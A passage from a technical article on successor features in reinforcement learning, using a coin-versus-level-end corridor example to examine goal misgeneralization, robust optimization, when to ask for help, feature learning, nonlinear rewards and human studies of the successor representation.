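They tested the method in five settings, including simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and glucose monitoring. Its worst-case returns were better than those of the earlier method from *Correlated Proxies*, which penalizes departures from the reference policy but still optimizes a single imperfect reward. In the traffic and pandemic settings, they also drew 1,000 reward vectors at each level of correlation, and their policies had higher and more stable average returns. A version that assumes the reward is linear in known features did best against the worst linear rewards, but did worse when the true reward used features missing from training. The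 method also needs a value for r. The researchers chose the value whose policy had the best worst-case return, and their choices ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

This guarantee doesn't cover the coin problem, because the theorem applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions the reference policy visits. A reference policy from the training levels never reaches the coin without the end, or the end without the coin. Outside the visited region the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad, so a strictly robust agent would avoid both targets. The fitted and true rewards are identical on the training levels, which makes their correlation 1 and the factor √(1 − r²) zero, but that doesn't justify trusting the fitted reward outside the region. The linear version has a related problem, because it requires the inverse of the feature matrix, which doesn't exist for the coin levels.

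This form of robustness can therefore prevent the agent from doing harm in unfamiliar territory, but it also keeps the agent from doing anything useful there. That tradeoff is worth making for lava, but at the junction it means the agent gives up a coin it knows how to reach.

### When is a question worth asking?

The agent could also ask for help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention this option for cases where designers can't produce any distinguishing levels before deployment. They cite work by Trinh and colleagues on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and can accept a penalty to ask an expert for the best action.

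In the corridor, suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the designers reward only the coin and an 80% chance that they reward only the end. The expected values are 0.2 for the coin and 0.8 for the end, as before, so without further information the agent goes right and expects a return of 0.310. If it could first ask which one they reward, it would go left in the 20% of cases where the answer is "the coin", and its expected return would rise by 0.2 × 0.656 = 0.131. It should therefore ask whenever asking would reduce its return by less than 0.131. An agent that stores only the weights (0.2, 0.4) takes the same route but sees no reason to ask.

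On an ordinary training level, both answers lead to the same route, so asking is no use there. Whether the answer would change the route is a more precise criterion for asking than unfamiliarity. An agent that asks whenever a level looks unfamiliar may ask about goals needlessly when only the arrangement of obstacles is new, and may fail to ask at the junction because it has seen everything there before.

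The agent can detect the difference using the matrix V from optimistic task inference. With the same thousand arrivals, it estimates that going right is better by 0.179, with a standard deviation of 0.933. If the uncertainty is Gaussian, there is a 42% chance that going left is better. For two routes on a training level, the uncertainty in the difference is close to zero. The agent could ask whenever this uncertainty is large and the answer would be useful enough to justify asking. Rupf and colleagues note that more efficient schemes are possible if the agent can decide when to request a reward label instead of receiving one at every step.

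The type of feedback the expert gives also matters. A reward label for the coin alone fixes x at 1. An instruction to go left shows only that 0.656x is greater than 0.387(1 − x), so x is above 0.37. The agent would then know what to do at this junction, but it might still choose wrongly at one where the coin is much farther away than the end. If the coin were 15 steps away and the end 1 step away, an instruction to fetch the coin would raise the lower limit on x to 0.81. An expert who gives only actions must therefore give them at several well-chosen junctions to narrow the weights as much as one reward label would.

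All these calculations assume the agent's features already distinguish the coin from the end. If they don't, V contains no uncertain direction for the missing distinction, and the agent won't know it has anything to ask.

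## Where does the separation of skill from goal break down?

Designers could repair the agent at the junction by changing two numbers, but only because it already had a stored policy for each route and a separate feature for each target. An agent trained from reward alone may have neither. Its predictions can also go out of date, and the reward its designers want may not be a weighted sum of anything it measures. (The CoinRun agents, whose actor and critic had different targets, didn't fit the split to begin with.)

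### Every prediction belongs to a policy

Suppose the agent has stored only "go right", which is all it would have needed if both targets had always been on the right. If it steps left at the junction and then follows "go right", it turns round and reaches the end on its twelfth step. ψ is therefore (0, 0.628) for stepping left and (0, 0.775) for stepping right. Neither prediction includes the coin, so with the true weights, (1, 0), the agent values both actions at zero.

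The agent does choose the coin when standing next to it, because the coin is then one step away. Elsewhere, if it breaks ties at random, it wanders until it reaches the cell next to the coin or the end. Its expected return is about 0.154, compared with 0.656 for going straight to the coin. Correcting the weights has replaced competent pursuit of the wrong target with a capability failure. The GPI guarantee still holds, but it only ensures a return at least as high as that of "go right", which is zero.

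With more practice, the agent could learn ψ for its new wandering behaviour. Its prediction for the coin would then rise with every step to the left, and acting on those predictions would take it straight to the coin. But this requires the agent to learn the consequences of a new policy, which it cannot do by changing the weights.

The policy behind ψ can also decide which target an agent chooses under the wrong weights. The table compares three agents at the junction. Each has a single stored policy, and its ψ for that policy is exactly right:

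| Stored policy | ψ for stepping left | ψ for stepping right | Choice under w* = (1, 0) | Choice under ŵ = (0.2, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go right" | (0, 0.628) | (0, 0.775) | tie | right |
| "Go left" | (0.656, 0) | (0.531, 0) | left | left |
| Wander at random | (0.154, 0.011) | (0.061, 0.030) | left | left |

A wanderer rarely reaches a distant target quickly, so its predictions shrink by about 37% with each extra step of distance, instead of 10%. The end is far enough away that even the weights (0.2, 0.4) favour the coin. Someone who watched these agents act on ŵ might conclude that two of them had learned the right goal, although all three have the same weights.

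Universal successor features reduce this problem by covering a large family of policies. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) computes the successor features of every possible policy. In each state these vectors form a convex set, because choosing between two policies at random averages their successor features in proportion to the probability of each. At the junction, the set is the triangle from the gradual-training example. For any weights, one of its corners has the highest value, so an agent that knew the whole triangle would go left as soon as its weights were correct.

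The method needs a lot of computation and an accurate model of the environment. It builds long policies out of shorter ones, combining every first action with every way of continuing. Brantley and colleagues tested it in small, known environments and write that their implementation doesn't scale to large, unknown ones. So complete independence from past policies is possible mainly where the designers already know the environment exactly.

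### When the coin and the wall share a feature

In the corridor, the designers chose the features. An agent that sees only pixels usually has to learn them, and a simple way is to adjust φ until φ·w predicts the reward. On ordinary coin levels, one feature is enough to predict it, equal to 1 when the agent reaches the coin and the end together and 0 otherwise.

The training data don't determine what this merged feature does when only one target is present. Suppose the network computes 0.2 for the coin alone and 0.8 for the end alone. The fitted weight is 1, and the agent values going left at 0.131 and going right at 0.310, as it did with two features and the weights (0.2, 0.4).

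The difference appears when the designers try to correct it. Suppose they give the agent three labels, with a reward of 1 for the coin alone, 0 for the end alone and 1 for both together. The best-fitting single weight is 0.714, which values the coin at 0.143 and the end at 0.571. Any positive weight makes the end worth four times as much as the coin. A weight of zero makes the agent indifferent to both, and a negative weight makes it avoid both. No weight on this feature can reproduce the true reward, because the mistake is now in φ and also in ψ, which predicts totals of the merged feature.

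Merging the features also removes almost all the uncertainty that could have prompted the agent to ask for help. After a thousand ordinary arrivals, the standard deviation of the difference in value between the two routes is about 0.006, compared with 0.933 when the features are separate.

*Composing Task Knowledge with Modular Successor Feature Approximators* (Carvalho, Filos and colleagues, 2023) measured how much worse an agent performs when it has to learn its features. In one environment, the agent practised picking up one type of object at a time, then was tested on picking up combinations of types while avoiding others. A standard network for universal successor features did well with hand-designed features, but its performance fell sharply when it learned the features from reward.

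They addressed this by dividing the network into modules. Each module keeps its own summary of the situation and uses it to compute its own features and successor features, with limited communication between modules. In the object task, this network learned its features and matched the network with hand-designed ones. However, the training tasks rewarded different objects separately, so the rewards contained the distinctions that the modules had to learn. On ordinary coin levels, no reward distinguishes the coin from the end of the level, so modules might separate the two by chance, but the reward doesn't train them to.

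An agent can also learn features without any reward. In *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*, Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019) look for "disentangled" features, which describe aspects of a scene that can change independently, such as an object's position and colour. They divide each of k features into m ranges and train one policy to bring each feature into each range. They prove that an agent can combine these km policies by GPI to solve at least (m + 1)ᵏ tasks. The extra 1 allows for tasks in which a feature doesn't matter. For example, with three features and five ranges each, 15 policies can solve at least 216 tasks.

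The proof requires that the agent can control each feature without disturbing the others. It also excludes tasks whose steps must come in a particular order, so it covers tidying toys into a box but not cooking a meal. In the coin example, the approach would rely on the levels rather than the labels to separate the coin from the end of the level. The agent has a basis for representing the two separately, before it learns which one is rewarded, if they vary independently during this reward-free stage, but not if they always appear together.

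An agent that learns φ and ψ together from the usual Bellman equation can also end up with features that are the same in every state. With γ = 0.9, suppose the network sets φ to 1 and ψ to 10 everywhere. The equation becomes 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10, which holds, so the training error is zero even though the features carry no information. Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* that the error is zero for any constant φ and ψ with φ = (1 − γ)ψ. When they trained such a network on images of a small two-room world, the successor features of different states became nearly identical.

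Their solution trains φ and ψ to make ψ·w satisfy the Bellman equation for the actual rewards, and separately trains w to predict each reward from φ. Constant features no longer give zero error, because the rewards vary. The resulting agents matched or outperformed earlier methods in two- and three-dimensional mazes and in controlling simulated bodies. But a feature that doesn't distinguish the coin from the end of the level predicts every reward on the ordinary levels perfectly, so this training doesn't rule it out either.

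Correcting the goal by repairing a merged feature later means relearning part of the skill. *Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke and Alameda-Pineda, 2023) points out that once an agent changes its features, it can't use the ψ functions from older tasks to choose among policies for new ones. If the designers split the merged feature in two, the agent can still walk right, but its old prediction of 0.310 is for a feature that no longer exists, so it has to relearn what walking right leads to.

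### When the corridor changes

An agent with the true weights, separate features and both stored policies can still have a capability failure if the corridor changes. In the changed corridor, a barrier closes the left-hand branch two steps from the junction, and a new door on the right leads to the coin in three steps. The agent's ψ still describes the old layout, so the agent values going left at 0.656, walks to the barrier and gets stuck, although the new route would earn 0.81.

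Learning from the collision is slow. Before the change, the coin was three steps from the cell beside the barrier, so the agent's prediction there starts at 0.81. Each collision leaves the agent in the same cell, so even an update that fully replaces the old prediction lowers it by only 10%. After three collisions the prediction is 0.59, below the 0.656 that the agent predicts for stepping back first. The agent then steps back one cell, where its prediction for going left is still 0.729, so it goes left again. It has to correct its predictions for these cells one after another, and none of this teaches it about the new door.

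Carvalho and colleagues explain in their review that when a route is blocked, an agent with a model of single steps can usually make a local change to the model. An agent that stores long-run values has to update many of them, because each value depends on many later steps. The successor representation has the same weakness because it adds up the consequences of individual transitions and discards the transitions themselves. In the matrix formula M = T(I − γT)⁻¹, changing one row of T can alter entries throughout M.

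The separation of skill from goal depends on which part of the world changes. It works when tasks share their dynamics and differ only in their rewards, because a change of reward does not change M. Barreto and colleagues chose this setting for most of their work.

### When the reward is not a sum

Suppose the designers want the agent to reach one of the two targets but not both. They give a reward of 1 for the coin alone, 1 for the end alone and 0 for both together, and they label equally many examples of each outcome. Fitting these rewards by least squares gives each target a weight of 1/3, so the predicted reward is 1/3 for either target alone and 2/3 for both. The agent therefore prefers to reach both, although the designers gave that outcome a reward of 0.

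No weight vector gives the right rewards, and more labels won't help, because the data already include every combination of the two features and the matrix E[φφᵀ] is invertible. The designers could add a third feature for "both at once" and give it a negative weight, but the agent would then have to learn ψ for that feature under each of its stored policies.

Reinke and Alameda-Pineda offer a general solution. Ordinary successor features keep only the expected total of each feature. Their method instead predicts how often each possible *combination* of features will occur. Write ξ(s, a, φ) for the expected discounted number of times that the feature vector φ will occur after action a. The action value is then

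Q(s, a) = Σ R(φ) ξ(s, a, φ),

where the sum runs over all possible feature vectors and R can be any reward function. For going left at the junction, ξ is 0.656 for "coin alone" and zero for "end alone" and "both". The agent multiplies these numbers by whatever rewards the designers choose. Skill and goal remain separate, with ξ in the place of ψ and R in the place of w.

The new method was tested in a version of Barreto and colleagues' four-room world, with objects that were orange or blue and shaped like boxes or triangles. Each agent learned 300 tasks in a row, with 20,000 steps per task. In the nonlinear tasks, every combination of colour and shape had its own random reward, so an orange box could be valuable even if orange triangles and blue boxes were not. Agents using ordinary successor features were given the best linear approximation to each task's rewards. They did about as well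 as agents using the new method when the rewards were nearly linear, but earned less than half as much when the linear approximation was worst.

In a driving task, the features were the distances to three markers, and the reward was highest at certain preferred distances. A weighted sum of the features can't represent such a reward, and ordinary successor features did worse than Q-learning, which reuses nothing from earlier tasks. But the new method's advantage depended on having the right features. When both kinds of agent had to learn their features in the object world, they performed about equally well.

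The extra flexibility also requires more memory. When the features are discrete, the method is equivalent to ordinary successor features with one feature for every combination of values, so ten yes-or-no properties require 1,024 features. In the driving task, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda avoided this growth by predicting each distance separately, which works only if the reward is a sum of separate functions, one for each distance.

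Without linearity, the coin agent would fail differently. Ordinary levels provide reward labels only for "nothing" and "both together". If the agent keeps R as a table that starts at zero, its entries for the coin alone and the end alone stay at zero, so at the junction it would pursue neither target instead of the wrong one. The fitted linear model gave the end a value of 0.8 because it had to divide one reward between two features. The same linearity assumption lets it generalize from old rewards to new combinations, which the table does not do.

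### Do people store predictions and rewards separately?

Psychologists can test this by changing either the rewards or the path to them. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task in which participants first see two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. For example, 1→3→5 might lead to 10 points and 2→4→6 to 1 point. In the next phase, participants start from 3 and 4, so they don't see 1 or 2. One condition swaps the rewards. The other swaps the final stimuli, so that 3 leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5. Participants then choose between 1 and 2. In both conditions, the better choice has changed from 1 to 2.

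A learner with a successor representation should adapt when the rewards trade places, but not when the final stimuli do. With γ = 0.9, its prediction from stimulus 1 includes 0.9 visits to stimulus 5, so stimulus 1 is worth 9 points. When the rewards trade places, that value drops to 0.9 and the value of stimulus 2 rises to 9. When the final stimuli trade places, the learner corrects its predictions from stimuli 3 and 4, but its prediction from stimulus 1 still includes stimulus 5, so it keeps choosing stimulus 1. A learner that plans one step at a time would adapt to both changes, while one that stores only the values of the starting stimuli would adapt to neither.

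*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) reported evidence of this difference from two behavioural studies. People adjusted more flexibly when rewards changed than when the sequence of events did. The researchers describe the successor representation as the basis of a subtler kind of habit, in which people can revise what an outcome is worth but keep their old expectations about how to reach it.

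Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, extended the test to 520 people, half of whom had high-risk drinking habits. Participants moved through ten states in a virtual apartment, collecting cash, or in a virtual bar, collecting drinks. They had 24 trials to learn which of four paths was best, and the first four took them along each path once. They then had nine trials that began partway along the paths, where something had changed. Finally, they made five choices from the original start without learning the outcomes. The researchers excluded anyone who hadn't learned to favour the best path in every condition.

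A successor representation can handle two of the changes: more reward in a place that had held a little, and a new reward in an empty place on a path that people had reason to visit. The changes also included changed transitions and a new reward in a place that people had little reason to visit. A standard successor representation should fail on the last change because it multiplies the new reward by a predicted number of visits close to zero. The agent with only "go right" fails at the junction for the same reason.

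Among the 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment task, the odds of switching to the new best path were about 1,190 times higher after the simple reward change than after the transition change. The exact ratio means little because there were almost no successful switches after the transition change, but the direction is clear. After a transition change, these people switched no more often than in a control condition where the best path stayed the same. Participants in the earlier study, however, had adapted somewhat to transition changes. Musial and colleagues speculate that the larger number of states in their task made step-by-step planning harder.

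Unexpectedly, people adapted to the reward in the rarely visited place about as well as to the other changes in reward, so their predictions can't have depended only on the path they had come to prefer. One explanation is that they had stored predictions for a random policy, which treats all four paths as equally likely. The four guided trials at the start may have made this easier. Such predictions are useful in the corridor, where an agent that stores ψ for random wandering goes left as soon as its weights are correct.

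A rival explanation is that people plan step by step but learn about changed rewards faster than about changed transitions. Musial and colleagues favour the random-policy account, which they hadn't specified before the experiment, but say they can't rule out planning. Across all participants, the best random-policy model fitted the choices slightly better than the best planning model. People also responded faster after transition changes (552 milliseconds on average) than after simple reward changes (599), although planning should take time in both cases. On either account, people represent what they expect to happen separately from what it is worth, so the uncertainty is mainly about the form of their predictions.

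The study also tested a version of the successor representation in which past goals limit what a person predicts. Someone at work, for example, would predict how often they will end up at the bar but not at home. A new reward at home would then add nothing to the value of any action, because there would be no prediction to multiply it by. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* had proposed this mechanism. Musial and colleagues looked for its clearest sign, worse performance when a reward appeared in a previously empty place, and found no reliable difference in either group of drinkers. However, a model that combined the random policy with a shorter list of predicted goals was among those that fitted best, so people may still leave some outcomes out of their predictions.

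How well people separated predictions from rewards depended on the setting. The odds of a successful switch were 73 times higher after the simple reward change than after the transition change in the apartment, but only about 9 times higher in the bar. High-risk and low-risk drinkers didn't differ here. In the fitted models, the difference between settings arises because people relied more on stored values in the bar. A stored value combines what an action leads to and what that is worth into one number.

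Reusing whole policies goes a step further, because people must apply an old way of acting to a new goal. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda cite multi-task learning experiments by Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021) as evidence that people transfer knowledge in a way similar to GPI. But reusing a policy successfully doesn't show that a person has learned the right goal. In the experiment by Musial and colleagues, participants saw the cash or drinks along the paths and had instructions to collect as much as possible. Unlike the coin agent, they didn't have to work out which of two things that always occurred together earned the reward.
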